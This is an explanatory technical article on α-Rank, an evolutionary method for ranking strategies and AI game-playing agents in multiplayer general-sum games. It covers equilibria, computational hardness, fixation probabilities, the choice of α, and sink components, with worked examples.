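# α-Rank and training agents for games with many players and mixed interests

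## What problem is α-Rank meant to solve?

α-Rank is a method in game theory for scoring strategies, or whole game-playing programs, by how much of the time populations of players would use them if players tended to copy whatever earns more. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed it for games with any number of players and any mixture of shared and opposed interests. The standard tool for analysing such games is the Nash equilibrium. It works well for two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the case for α-Rank rests on what goes wrong with it elsewhere.

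### Games and their equilibria

In a normal-form game, K players choose strategies at the same time, and each player k has a finite set of strategies Sᵏ. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, and a payoff function Mᵏ gives player k a number for every profile. A two-player game can be written as a table in which each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses the example of Bach or Stravinsky (also known as Battle of the Sexes), in which two people each pick a concert.

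| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A game is zero-sum if the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. A game whose cells all add up to some other constant works the same way, because subtracting a fixed amount from a player's payoffs doesn't change anyone's preferences. In a general-sum game, the totals may vary from cell to cell. Here the totals are 5 and 0, and both players want to meet but disagree about where.

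Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their strategies. Payoffs then become expected payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In symbols, max Mᵏ(x′, x⁻ᵏ) = Mᵏ(xᵏ, x⁻ᵏ) for every player k, where x⁻ᵏ is the other players' mixed strategies and the maximum is over all of k's strategies x′.

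The concert game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, both players choose the same concert, either Bach or Stravinsky. In the third, the row player picks Bach with probability 3/5 and the column player picks it with probability 2/5. The column player then expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from Bach and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from Stravinsky, so has no reason to change. The same is true of the row player. Both players do worse at this equilibrium because they choose different concerts with probability 13/25. Each earns 1.2 on average, compared with at least 2 at either of the other equilibria.

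The players would do better if a mediator flipped a coin and sent them both to the same concert. Neither would gain by disobeying, because the other would be at that concert, and each would earn 2.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over strategy profiles. A mediator draws a profile from it and recommends to each player their part, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the coin toss is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices are not independent. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria because the conditions on the mediator's distribution are linear. There are also more of them. For example, a coin with any bias would give one in this game.

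### Games whose strategies are whole agents

Nobody can write out such a table for Go or poker, where a strategy is a complete plan for every possible position. Researchers instead analyse a meta-game, or empirical game. Its strategies are a handful of whole agents or styles of play, and its payoffs are average results from many simulated or recorded games between them. Wellman and colleagues trace the method to work on automated bidding and pricing around 2001.

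In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) built a payoff table from match results of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It compares three of AlphaGo's strongest versions, which differ in their use of a value network that judges positions, a policy network that proposes moves, and rollouts (quick simulated playouts). Each entry gives the win rate of the row version against the column version.

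| | All three | No rollouts | No value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three** | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| **No rollouts** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| **No value network** | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Ranking these agents requires no theory, since the full version beats both others and the version without a value network comes second. Tuyls and colleagues then added Zen, an older commercial program, and found a cycle that no order from best to worst can represent: the version of AlphaGo with only a value network beat the one with only a policy network, which beat Zen, which beat the value-network version.

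Unlike Go, an auction among three bidders has more than two players and is not zero-sum. Wellman and colleagues simulated a series of three auctions in which each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of the goods already won. They ran each distinct combination of strategies 10,000 times. Each bidder earns 51.5 on average when all three bid 30%, but 22.0 when all three bid 70%. The bidders compete with one another but share an interest in low prices.

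A meta-game covers only the agents that researchers include, and its payoffs are estimates. Tuyls and colleagues proved that if every estimated payoff is within ε of the true average, a Nash equilibrium of the estimated payoff table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game restricted to those agents, meaning that no player could gain more than 2ε by switching to another of them. The table has |S|ⁿ profiles for n players with |S| agents available to each, so it grows exponentially with the number of players.

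### Computing an equilibrium, and choosing one

The table can be solved for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each agent a weight. Omidshafiei and colleagues raise three difficulties with evaluating agents this way, the first of which is computing the equilibrium.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) defines it formally through a problem called End-of-the-Line. The problem uses a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. One given node has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find the end of the path that begins there, or an end of some other path. A solution always exists because the path from the given node must stop somewhere. However, the graph may have exponentially many nodes, and the input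 contains only two short programs, which compute the next and previous nodes. Following the path always leads to a solution but may take exponentially many steps.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and is among the hardest problems in it (Goldberg, 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). A fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and most researchers believe none exists. The more familiar label "NP-complete" does not fit because NP consists of yes-or-no questions (Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*), and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

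Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Extensions to three players soon followed, and Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved the result for two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. Roughgarden (2018) summarizes the proof in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. It constructs a two-player game in which every Nash equilibrium amounts to a gate-by-gate simulation of the circuits that define an End-of-the-Line problem, so finding an equilibrium also solves that problem.

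Even approximate equilibria can be hard to compute. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a profile is an ε-equilibrium when no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so every profile is a 1-equilibrium. The best known polynomial-time algorithms get ε down to about 0.31 for two players and about 0.5 for three. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if End-of-the-Line takes close to exponential time, then for any fixed ε below 1 there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can reach it. Recent preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic present subexponential-time algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT, which refute a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Deng and colleagues note that this does not directly contradict the PPAD version, which is the assumption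 they use, because its original wording allows for speedups as large as those algorithms achieve.

These hardness results all concern the worst case as tables grow. They don't rule out solving a particular meta-game with three or nine agents, and Nash remains by far the most common solution concept in work on empirical games. The hardness matters more when a procedure has to solve a new, larger table at every step, as some training methods do.

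The second difficulty is that a game may have several equilibria, and the definition gives no rule for choosing among them. This would be a problem even if equilibria were easy to compute. In the concert game, the row player's weight on Bach is 1, 0 or 3/5, depending on the equilibrium, so a ranking based on "the" equilibrium is undefined. The problem is worse when players choose separately. If the row player aims for the Bach equilibrium and the column player for the Stravinsky one, they go to different concerts and both get nothing. One could pick the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given total is NP-hard. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, see no principled remedy for multiplicity that is also feasible to compute.

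Two-player zero-sum games largely avoid both problems. The row player can find the mixed strategy x with the highest worst-case payoff by maximising a number v, subject to the condition that x earns at least v against each of the opponent's strategies. This is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The column player solves the corresponding program to minimise the row player's best payoff, and the optimal value is the same v. Having several equilibria also does little harm. Any strategy that guarantees the row player v forms an equilibrium with any strategy that holds the row player to v, so two players who have different equilibria in mind still play an equilibrium, with the same payoffs. The weights on strategies may still vary. If Rock-Paper-Scissors contained two identical copies of Rock, their joint weight of one third could fall on either copy.

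Zero-sum games are guaranteed to avoid these difficulties only when they have two players. Any two-player general-sum game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The resulting three-player game has the same equilibria as the original and the same difficulties.

### Learning that does not settle

Economists have often answered such complaints by saying that players will get to an equilibrium in the end, whether or not anyone can compute it. The third difficulty is that they may not. To see what happens over time one needs a model of how behaviour changes, and a common one is the replicator dynamics from evolutionary biology. Imagine a very large population for each of two players. Let xᵢ be the share of the first population that uses strategy i, and yⱼ the share of the second that uses strategy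 j, with payoff tables A and B. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ((xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy)

(Ay)ᵢ is the payoff to strategy i against the current mix of opponents, and xᵀAy is the average payoff in the first population. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than this average and shrinks if it earns less, while a strategy that nobody uses stays unused. In a symmetric game, a single population plays against itself, and the equation becomes dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

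In the concert game the dynamics do reach an equilibrium, but which one depends on the starting point. If the initial shares choosing Bach in the two populations add up to more than 1, both populations move to Bach, and if they add up to less, both move to Stravinsky. Only a sum of exactly 1 leads to the mixed equilibrium.

When the strategies form a cycle, the dynamics may never reach an equilibrium. Tuyls and colleagues found that the population shares in the meta-game with Zen circle around a mixed equilibrium. That meta-game is a two-player zero-sum game, so this class of games avoids the first two difficulties but still has the third, at least under these dynamics. In games with three or more strategies per player, the motion can even be chaotic. Some learning rules converge to correlated equilibria or looser versions of them, but usually only the players' average behaviour over time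 converges. Omidshafiei and colleagues object that this average reveals little about what the players are doing at any moment.

A theorem from 2023 gives a game with three strategies per player in which no learning rule can always find a Nash equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that the result is limited, because the game depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has and the theorem demands an especially strong form of convergence. Without those conditions, a convergent rule is easy to state: pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. However, computing even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges is similarly hard to compute, so that one with easily computed steps would imply fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. The conjecture is open. Some rules are known to converge in special classes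 of games, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to deviate.

Instead of looking for equilibria, researchers could study how each strategy's share of a population changes over time, and they did this by drawing the changes. Three shares that sum to one fit in a triangle, with arrows for the direction of change, and four fit in a tetrahedron. With five or more, only slices can be drawn. Tuyls and colleagues looked at nine Go programs three at a time, which allows 84 different triangles. With two populations, each has its own triangle, and any change in one population's shares changes the arrows in the other's triangle. The equations extend easily to any number of players, but the pictures become impractical, and even a readable picture doesn't provide a ranking.

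Because evolving populations can fail to converge, Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed scoring strategies by where those populations spend their time. They introduced α-Rank to evaluate and rank agents in this way, and applied it to data from AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, simulated soccer and poker. In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) also used α-Rank to guide training. They built on Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a training loop that repeatedly solves a meta-game and adds new agents trained against the solution. Earlier versions of PSRO used Nash equilibria as the solution, with theory and experiments mostly confined to two-player zero-sum games. Muller and colleagues replaced Nash equilibria with α-Rank to extend PSRO to general-sum games with more players.

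## How does α-Rank turn a table of payoffs into a ranking?

α-Rank gives each player in a game its own population and scores every strategy profile by the share of time that the populations would spend on it in the long run. These shares follow from the payoff table by a fixed calculation, so nobody has to simulate the populations. Omidshafiei and colleagues calculate how likely each population is to switch from one strategy to another, collect these probabilities in a matrix, and solve for the long-run shares, which give the ranking.

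### Populations that copy

α-Rank models a game with K players as K populations of m individuals each. Every individual has one strategy from its player's set. In each round, the model picks one individual at random from each population, and those K individuals play the game. Members of the same population never play each other, because they are alternative candidates for the same role.

The model also picks two individuals from one population. The first may copy the second's strategy, which is more likely if that strategy earns more, or keep its own. Very rarely, it mutates, switching to a random strategy. A strategy that has died out can return only through mutation.

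A full description of this process would record how many individuals use each strategy. With three players, two strategies each and m = 50, there are 51³ = 132,651 possible states. There are far fewer states to track when mutations are rare. Without mutation, copying eventually leaves each population uniform, with all its members using one strategy. If mutations are rare enough, a new mutant's strategy either spreads through its whole population or disappears before the next mutation occurs anywhere. So at most one population is mixed at any moment, and it contains only two strategies.

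Fudenberg and Imhof proved the result behind this shortcut in 2006. As the mutation rate approaches zero, the process spends almost all its time in uniform states, and a much smaller Markov chain gives the share of time in each. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. In the smaller chain, each state is a strategy profile, with one strategy per population, so the three-player game has 8 states instead of 132,651. Some software, such as the evolutionary game theory library egttools, can build both the small chain and the full one.

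The shortcut makes α-Rank less realistic. Only one population can change at a time, and the others stay fixed until the change has succeeded or failed, but learning programs often update all the players at once.

### The chance that a mutant takes over

Suppose that everyone in population k uses strategy σ, and one individual mutates to τ. All the other populations are uniform, so both strategies face the same opponents, s⁻ᵏ, and their payoffs come straight from the table. Let Δ = Mᵏ(τ, s⁻ᵏ) − Mᵏ(σ, s⁻ᵏ), the amount by which the mutant earns more. When an individual using σ compares itself with one using τ, it copies τ with probability

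1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ))

In the reverse comparison, the individual using τ copies σ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(αΔ)). This is the logistic rule, which the evolutionary literature calls the Fermi rule after a formula in physics. The parameter α is the ranking intensity. If α is 0, individuals copy with probability 1/2 regardless of payoffs. If α is very large, they almost always copy a strategy with a higher payoff and almost never copy one with a lower payoff. Other copying rules would work, but Omidshafiei and colleagues chose this one because it is widely used and leads to a simple formula.

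The formula gives the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over its whole population. To derive it, suppose that p of the m individuals currently use τ. The model picks two individuals, and the first may copy the second. The number using τ rises to p + 1 if a σ individual copies a τ individual, and falls to p − 1 if a τ individual copies a σ individual. The model is equally likely to pick the two in either order, so only the copying probabilities matter. Their ratio makes a fall r = e^(−αΔ) times as likely as a rise. This ratio is the same for every p because members of a population don't play each other, so their payoffs don't depend on how common their strategy is.

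Now let h(p) be the probability that τ takes over when p individuals use it, so h(0) = 0 and h(m) = 1. Until one of these ends is reached, h(p) is the average of h(p + 1) and h(p − 1), weighted by how likely a rise is compared with a fall. Rearranging gives

h(p + 1) − h(p) = r (h(p) − h(p − 1))

Each additional mutant therefore raises the chance of success by r times as much as the one before. The first raises it by h(1), the second by r h(1), and so on, and all m increases must add up to 1. This means that h(1)(1 + r + r² + … + r^(m−1)) = 1. Summing the series gives the fixation probability

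ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

If the strategies earn the same payoff, then r = 1, the series adds up to m, and ρ = 1/m. This is expected, because each of the m individuals is then equally likely to be the one whose strategy takes over the population.

With α = 0.1 and m = 50, the probabilities are as follows.

| Mutant's payoff compared with the others | Probability of taking over |
|---|---|
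| 1 higher | 0.096 |
| The same | 0.02 |
| 1 lower | 0.0007 |

In this example, an individual that compares itself with one that has a higher payoff copies it only 52.5% of the time. But a takeover needs many such steps, and this small bias accumulates, so a mutant that gains 1 is about 134 times as likely to take over the population as one that loses 1. In general, the ratio for a gain versus a loss of Δ is e^((m−1)αΔ), which grows exponentially with the population size m.

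Even so, more than nine in ten mutants with a higher payoff fail. A lone mutant may well copy one of its 49 neighbours before any of them copies it, and then its strategy is gone. As the population size m grows, the probability of success falls slightly for a mutant that gains 1, from 0.096 to 0.095, and falls to zero for one that loses 1. Raising α increases the probability that the mutant with the higher payoff succeeds, to 63% at α = 1 and more than 99% at α = 5.

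For very large populations, Omidshafiei and colleagues proved a link to the replicator dynamics described in the previous section. Once a mutant strategy has an appreciable share x of its population, this share changes at the rate x(1 − x) tanh(αΔ/2). The replicator equation for two strategies is the same except that it has the payoff difference Δ in place of the tanh term, which levels off when Δ is large. This match holds only for populations with two strategies present, so α-Rank does not capture the detail of how three or more strategies behave when mixed together.

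### From one profile to the next

The next step puts these probabilities into a transition matrix C, with one row and one column for each profile. Player k has |Sᵏ| − 1 alternatives to the current strategy, so the number of possible mutations from any profile is the sum of |Sᵏ| − 1 over all players. The model treats each of these mutations as equally likely, with probability

η = 1 / Σₖ(|Sᵏ| − 1)

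If profiles i and j differ in exactly one player's strategy, the entry Cᵢⱼ is ηρ, where η is the probability that a mutant playing that player's strategy in j appears and ρ is the probability that it takes over. If they differ in more than one, the entry is 0. The diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ makes the row add up to 1 and is the probability that a mutant appears but fails to take over. Because η is the same for every possible mutant, a player with ten strategies receives nine times as many mutants as a player with two.

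The ranking comes from the stationary distribution π, the distribution over profiles that a step of the chain leaves unchanged (πᵀC = πᵀ). Its entries sum to 1, and πᵢ is the long-run share of steps that the chain spends at profile i. With finite payoffs and a finite α, every fixation probability is above zero, however small, so the chain can get from any profile to any other by changing one player's strategy at a time. The stationary distribution is therefore unique and doesn't depend on where the chain starts.

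A simple way to calculate π is to start with equal weights on all profiles and multiply by C until the weights stop changing. The size of the matrix C depends on the number of profiles, so it becomes very large when there are many players.

Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked strategies for three-player Kuhn poker, a card game in which each player receives one card. Each player had four strategies, numbered 0 to 3. Strategy 0 played at random, and each later one was an approximate best response to a mixture of the opponents' earlier strategies. This gives 64 profiles and η = 1/9. The profile in which player 1 used strategy 2 and the others used strategy 3 scored highest, at 0.22. The profile in which everyone used strategy 3 came second, at 0.14.

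These scores are for profiles, but one can score a single player's strategy by adding up the scores of all the profiles that contain it. In the poker example, player 3 uses strategy 3 in each of the seven highest-ranked profiles, whose scores add up to about 0.74.

### A three-player game worked in full

In a three-player version of matching pennies, each player shows Heads (H) or Tails (T). Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. A player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. The table lists the eight profiles, with choices and payoffs in player order.

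| Profile | Payoffs | Switches that raise the player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3, to HHT |
| HHT | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2, to HTT |
| HTT | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1, to TTT |
| TTT | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3, to TTH |
| TTH | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2, to THH |
| THH | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1, to HHH |
| HTH | 0, 0, 0 | Player 1, to TTH; player 2, to HHH; player 3, to HTT |
| THT | 0, 0, 0 | Player 1, to HHT; player 2, to TTT; player 3, to THH |

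The first six profiles form a cycle. In each, exactly one player is dissatisfied, and that player's switch leads to the next profile, where a different player is dissatisfied. In HTH and THT, all three players are dissatisfied, and a switch by any of them leads into the cycle.

Each of the three players has one alternative strategy, so η = 1/3. A mutant that gains 1 takes over with probability a, and one that loses 1 takes over with probability b. From a profile on the cycle, the chain moves forward with probability a/3, back with probability b/3, and to HTH or THT with probability b/3. Otherwise it stays. From HTH or THT, it moves to each of three profiles on the cycle with probability a/3. With α = 0.1 and m = 50, a/3 is 0.032 and b/3 is 0.0002, so the chain stays at a cycle profile about 97% of the time.

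The game looks the same from every profile on the cycle, apart from the names of the players and the sides of the coins, so all six have the same weight, c. HTH and THT share another weight, z. In the long run, the chain must leave HTH as often as it arrives there. It leaves with probability a, and it arrives from three cycle profiles with probability b/3 each, so za = cb. This gives z = c × b/a = c e^(−(m−1)α). The weights sum to 1, so 6c + 2z = 1, and with m = 50 they are as follows.

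| α | Each of the six cycle profiles | HTH and THT, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.138 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.000 |

Under strong selection, then, α-Rank gives 1/6 to each profile on the cycle and nothing to the other two.

The game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each player shows Heads half the time. If player 1 favoured Heads even slightly, player 3's best response would be to always show Tails. Player 2 would then show Tails to match player 3, and player 1 would do better to show Tails as well. The same argument rules out favouring Tails. Because the players choose independently, each of the eight profiles has probability 1/8, so they play HTH or THT, where nobody earns anything, a quarter of the time.

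Each player earns 1/2 on average at the Nash equilibrium. On the cycle, two of the three players are satisfied at any time, and they take turns being the unsatisfied one, so each averages 2/3. Each player shows Heads half the time in both cases, so the higher payoff comes entirely from the correlation between their choices, which independent mixed strategies cannot express.

The weights on the cycle also form a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator drew one of the six profiles at random and told player 1 to show Heads, the profile would be HHH, HHT or HTT. Player 2 shows Heads in two of these three, so player 1 would succeed with probability 2/3 by obeying and 1/3 by disobeying. The same is true of the other players. α-Rank doesn't guarantee this in other games, because it doesn't check whether a player would gain by disobeying.

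### One population instead of several

If a two-player game is symmetric, meaning both players have the same strategies and the game looks the same from either side, α-Rank needs only one population. This is the usual setting for comparing programs that play Go or chess. The states of the chain are then the n strategies instead of the n² profiles, η is 1/(n − 1), and each strategy gets a score directly.

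The other difference is that the individuals now play members of their own population. In the version Omidshafiei and colleagues use, two individuals play each other and then compare their payoffs from that game. The payoff difference becomes Δ = M(τ, σ) − M(σ, τ), where M(τ, σ) is the payoff to τ against σ. In the previous section's AlphaGo table, the full version won 99% of its games against the version without rollouts, so Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The rest of the fixation formula is unchanged.

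This comparison leaves out how well a strategy does against itself. That doesn't matter when one side's gain is the other's loss, because every strategy then earns the same against itself, but it can matter a great deal in games with shared interests. Suppose two friends each earn 3 if both go to hear Bach, 2 if both go to hear Stravinsky, and 0 if they go to different concerts. The single-population version compares the two strategies only when they meet each other, where both earn 0, so it treats them as tied and gives each a score of 1/2, although both friends prefer Bach.

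With a separate population for each friend, α-Rank instead gives the Bach profile 0.993 of the weight when α = 0.1 and m = 50. A mutant who leaves a Bach meeting loses 3, while one who leaves a Stravinsky meeting loses only 2, so the Bach profile is harder to disrupt.

The single-population version can also compare average payoffs against the whole population, instead of the payoffs from one game. Bach-goers would then benefit from meeting each other, and Bach would score about 0.92 with the same settings. The formula is more complicated in general, because the payoffs depend on how many individuals use each strategy, but it becomes simple again when payoffs are win rates. scorio, a software library for ranking AI models, uses this approach. If τ wins a fraction P of its comparisons with σ, the payoff difference is (P − 1/2) × m/(m − 1), whatever the mixture in the population. This is about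 half the difference from a single game, 2P − 1, so α has to be about twice as large for the same effect.

Published α-Rank scores are hard to compare unless their settings are known. The default in scorio is α = 1, where even a model that wins every comparison has only a 0.40 probability of taking over, and scores still depend heavily on the size of each model's advantage.

### How large α has to be

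α-Rank's scores have a clear game-theoretic meaning only under strong selection, where a population essentially never adopts a strategy that earns less. As *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes, the correspondence holds in the limit of infinite α. How large a finite α must be to come close depends on the payoffs. Only the product αΔ appears in the fixation formula, so multiplying all payoffs by 10 has the same effect as multiplying α by 10. An α that suits win rates between 0 and 1 may be far too high for payoffs in the thousands.

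Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small α, increasing it exponentially, and stopping when the ranking no longer changes. For 56 versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in its training, the order changed little with α. But the scores change a lot in another of their examples, a biased form of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose Nash equilibrium plays Rock with probability 1/16, Paper with 5/8 and Scissors with 5/16.

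This equilibrium arises when Rock wins 1 against Scissors, Paper wins 0.5 against Rock, and Scissors wins 0.1 against Paper, and the loser loses the same amount. For these payoffs, the single-population version with m = 50 gives these scores.

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.369 | 0.384 | 0.246 |
| 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.677 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.192 | 0.668 | 0.140 |
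| 10 | 0.317 | 0.366 | 0.317 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The three strategies have equal scores at both ends of the sweep. At α = 0, payoffs have no effect, so every mutant is equally likely to take over. At α = 100, a mutant that beats the current strategy is almost certain to take over. Each strategy loses to exactly one other, so the population cycles through all three and spends equal time on each.

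In between, Paper leads because the population tends to stay on Paper once it gets there. Only Scissors beats Paper, and by so little that at α = 1 a Scissors mutant takes over a Paper population just 18% of the time. A Paper mutant takes over a Rock population 63% of the time, and a Rock mutant takes over a Scissors population 86% of the time.

Increasing α tenfold at a time can make the ranking look settled too early. In the middle rows of the table, between α = 0.1 and α = 1, the order stays the same and Paper's score hardly moves, although the ranking is still not settled. Mutants with lower payoffs stop succeeding once (m − 1)αΔ is large, but those with higher payoffs become almost certain to succeed only once αΔ itself is large. With m = 50, the second condition requires an α about 50 times as high as the first. A safer test is to check that α times the smallest genuine payoff difference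 is at least about 5, which makes the corresponding mutant more than 99% likely to succeed.

The three-player matching game reaches its final scores at a much lower α. All its payoff differences are equal, so every profitable switch is equally likely to succeed at any α, and the scores stop changing once the unprofitable switches become negligible.

### Very large and infinite α in software

OpenSpiel, an open-source collection of games and learning algorithms introduced in *OpenSpiel* (2019), includes an implementation of α-Rank. In the documentation's examples, the program checks whether a two-player game is symmetric. If so, it uses the single-population version, and otherwise it gives each player a population. The examples set α to 100, which reproduces the Kuhn poker scores above. When the range of possible payoffs is unknown, the documentation recommends a function that performs the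 sweep and plots the scores.

Choosing a very large α would avoid the sweep, but computers can't represent the resulting probabilities. With α = 100 and m = 50, a mutant whose payoff is 1 lower than the current strategy's takes over with a probability of roughly e^(−4900). Standard floating-point can't represent positive numbers below about e^(−745), so the computer rounds this to zero.

Rounding very small probabilities to zero can mean that the ranking is no longer unique. In the concert game from the previous section, a player who leaves either concert on their own lowers their payoff by 2 or 3. If the computer rounds the probabilities of both departures to zero, the chain can never leave whichever concert it reaches first, and any division of the weight between the two concerts is a stationary distribution. The scorio code also replaces very small probabilities with zero, but the ranking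 stays unique in the comparisons it makes, because at least one of any two models can always replace the other. The chain therefore can't have two separate places to get stuck.

*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* describes two ways of handling this in practice. One is to use a large but finite α, and the other is to set α to infinity and then adjust the matrix slightly so that every profile remains reachable. In the infinite-α limit, before this adjustment, a mutant with a higher payoff always takes over, one with a lower payoff never does, and one with an equal payoff does so with probability 1/m.

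OpenSpiel's code has a setting for infinite α that makes the adjustment with a small fixed error probability, ε. A mutant that earns more takes over with probability 1 − ε, and one that earns less takes over with probability ε, regardless of the size of the difference. In the three-player matching game with ε = 0.01, the cycle profiles get 0.166 each and the other two get 0.002 each, almost the same as with the fixation formula at α = 0.1. In the biased Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the setting gives the equal scores without a sweep over α.

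The two methods can give different results when a game has more than one stable outcome. In the game where both friends prefer Bach, with a separate population for each friend and m = 50, the fixation formula makes the Bach profile e^(49α) times as likely as the Stravinsky profile. Raising α therefore pushes Bach's share towards 1. With a fixed ε, leaving Bach is as likely as leaving Stravinsky, because the code doesn't account for the size of the loss, even though leaving Bach lowers a player's payoff by 3 and leaving Stravinsky lowers it by 2. Each profile then gets about half of the weight, and reducing ε doesn't change this.

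## Which outcomes keep their weight when selection is strong?

When α is very large, a strategy that earns less than the current one essentially never takes over a population. α-Rank's Markov chain then moves only through switches that raise the switching player's payoff or leave it unchanged. It ends up in groups of profiles that it cannot leave through such switches, so these groups keep all the weight. Finding them requires knowing which switches raise a player's payoff, but not by how much.

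### The response graph and its sinks

The response graph of a game has a node for every strategy profile. An arrow leads from one profile to another if they differ in only one player's strategy and that player earns more at the second. The last column of the table of profiles lists all the arrows for the three-player matching game in the previous section.

A sink component is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and within which following arrows can lead from any profile to any other. In the matching game, the only sink component is the cycle of six profiles, which excludes HTH and THT. Every game has at least one sink component because it has finitely many profiles, so a walk along the arrows can't keep reaching new profiles from which it can't return.

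Every profile outside the sinks has a path of arrows leading to a sink. At infinite α, each time the chain visits such a profile, it therefore has some chance of moving on to a sink and never returning. This eventually happens, so the profile's long-run share of time is zero.

A sink with a single profile is a pure Nash equilibrium, where nobody randomises. No arrow leaves the profile, so no player can gain by switching strategy alone. Switching to a mixed strategy wouldn't help either, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs of the strategies it mixes. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium is a sink by itself, because no arrow leaves it. The concert game has two such sinks, one for each concert.

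In the single-population version, the nodes are strategies and each arrow points to the strategy that wins the match. When Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked seven versions of AlphaGo, the full version scored 1.0 and the others scored zero, as expected if no other version beats it. In simulated soccer, six agents shared nearly all the weight, with scores from 0.42 to 0.04.

### Ties, and an older name for sinks

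When a switch leaves a player's payoff unchanged, Omidshafiei and colleagues draw arrows in both directions between the two profiles, while Muller and colleagues draw none. The choice affects which equilibria count as sinks, as in this game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Up-Left is a pure Nash equilibrium, because the row player earns 1 either way and the column player would lose by switching. It is a sink if ties get no arrows. If ties do get arrows, one leads from Up-Left to Down-Left, where the column player gains by moving to Right. No arrow leaves Down-Right, so Up-Left is no longer part of any sink. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger example. In general, single-profile sinks are exactly the pure Nash equilibria if ties get no arrows. If ties do get arrows, they are exactly the strict equilibria,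 where every switch would lower the switching player's payoff, as Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) note in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*.

Drawing arrows for ties gives a better description of α-Rank. A mutant with an equal payoff takes over with probability 1/m however large α is, so the row player's population eventually drifts from Up to Down, and all the weight goes to Down-Right.

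In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) introduced sink components under the name "sink equilibria". They focused on a graph whose arrows are best responses, so a player who switches always picks the strategy with the highest payoff. α-Rank's graph has more arrows, because at infinite α any mutant that earns more than the current strategy is certain to take over, even if another strategy would earn still more. Goemans and colleagues used sinks to measure how much total payoff a group can lose when each member pursues their own interests. They valued each sink by the average total payoff along a random walk on it.

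Omidshafiei and colleagues also use a random walk confined to one sink, which they call a Markov-Conley chain. All switches that raise the switching player's payoff are equally likely. Ties, which leave that payoff unchanged, are also equally likely to one another, but less likely than gains. With the remaining probability, the walk stays where it is. They prove that α-Rank's chain follows these rules at infinite α, with each tie 1/m times as likely as a gain. Doubling one player's payoffs, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the chain because each switch remains a gain, a tie or a loss.

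### Conley's theorem

The random walk is easy to analyse, but Omidshafiei and colleagues wanted it to reflect how populations learn under the replicator dynamics, where all the populations change continuously and at the same time. Those dynamics can cycle or behave chaotically, so the researchers first had to define what it means for the dynamics to "end up" somewhere, using a theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978.

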